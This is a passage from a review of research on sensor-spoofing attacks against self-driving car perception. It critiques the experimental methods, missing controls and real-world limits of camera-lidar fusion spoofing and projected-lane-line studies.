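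Khan and Hasan conclude that agreement between the sensors defeated the fusion. To show this, they would need to repeat the test with only the fake picture and with only the fake lidar points, and they report neither result. PointPillars was originally designed for lidar data alone, so the fake points might have produced a similar detection rate by themselves. If so, the pasted picture contributed little. A test with real cars and pedestrians at the same distances would show whether the system also detects real objects there about 85.5 per cent of the time. The fake objects came from KITTI's training scenes, so the detector may have been trained on some of them.

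The test shows less about what an attacker could do. The pasted picture represents an infrared projection and the added points represent lidar spoofing, but Khan and Hasan used no attack equipment and leave that to future work. In their survey, Khan, Islam and Hasan describe the same method and list what it omits: infrared light weakens with distance, cameras have filters that block much of it, strong light can saturate the sensor, and false lidar echoes need precise timing. They explicitly do not claim the attack would work in all real conditions.

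The two false signals would also have to stay aligned while the car moves. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 70 centimetres during a 50-millisecond mismatch, which is more than the width of a pedestrian. Each KITTI test used a single moment, so the signals did not have to stay aligned over time.

The two papers share two authors, an insertion method and a detector, but it is unclear whether they report the same experiment. In the survey's only example, the system gave the fake pedestrian a confidence of 0.74 and a real car 0.43. In the example in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, the scores are 0.59 and 0.83. The preparation also differs, as the survey used pedestrian pictures from KITTI's validation data and synthetic lidar clusters with a density matched to real pedestrians. Neither paper explains how the survey's example relates to the 400 scenes. They are best read as two reports from one line of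 work, and the 85.5 per cent figure comes from only one of them.

In the mirror study, Yahia and colleagues measured a real physical effect but tested it on a lidar-based detector, while Khan and Hasan tested fusion with data that did not come from a measured attack. A test combining the two would place measured lidar errors in a scan, pair it with the camera image recorded at the same moment, and run the fusion system over the vehicle's whole approach.

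### Tests in which the car responds

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on small research cars that steered themselves around a track using one camera. The cars travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second. The team ran each attack ten times, and each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack.

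Most of the attacks happened in software. Some altered the camera pictures or the steering commands, and others delayed or dropped frames. The only attack in front of the camera used a projector to put false lane lines on the track. The table gives the average steering deviation in the car's own steering units.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the steering command | 0.72 | 0.3% |
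| Repeatedly optimised pixel changes | 0.42 | 68.5% drop |
| Projected lane lines | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Dropping frames | below 0.1 | 74.8% drop |
| Delaying frames | below 0.1 | 75.4% drop |

The projected lines show that a false pattern in front of a real camera can change a car's steering while the rest of the system works normally. The size of the effect is harder to judge because Nguyen and colleagues compared the steering in each frame with the average over a clean run, so ordinary bends in the track also add to the measured deviation.

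The dropped-frame result fits the tracker example, because the car could steer well enough from the frames it still received. At about 7.5 frames a second, a car moving at 1 to 2 metres per second travels 13 to 26 centimetres between frames, but at 50 km/h it would travel 1.8 metres. A fault that is harmless to a slow research car may therefore be serious at road speed.

Adding faults to a live camera feed can also slow the car's computer. Calculating the optimised pixel changes cut the frame rate by more than two-thirds, so part of the steering deviation may have come from the delay. A real sensor attack would not use the car's computer in this way. Researchers who simulate colour strips or laser bands on a moving vehicle should prepare the fault in advance or run the simulator on a separate computer. They should also include a control run with the same processing delay but unaltered images.

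The cars had no second sensor to check the camera against, and they did not drive in complex traffic. Errors that changed the steering in these tests may not affect a more complete driving system. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70 per cent of objects to be misdetected but did not affect the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included.

The laser overlays that Köhler and colleagues used, including those for their simulated car, leave out the camera's automatic exposure and focus. They found that most of their laser settings did not trigger these functions, but they could not rule this out for other cameras. They also expect a car's other cameras or lidar to compensate for some of the damage, provided that the car can identify which sensor is unreliable. A closed-loop test of laser bands would therefore need to include the camera's frame-to-frame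 response and the other sensors.
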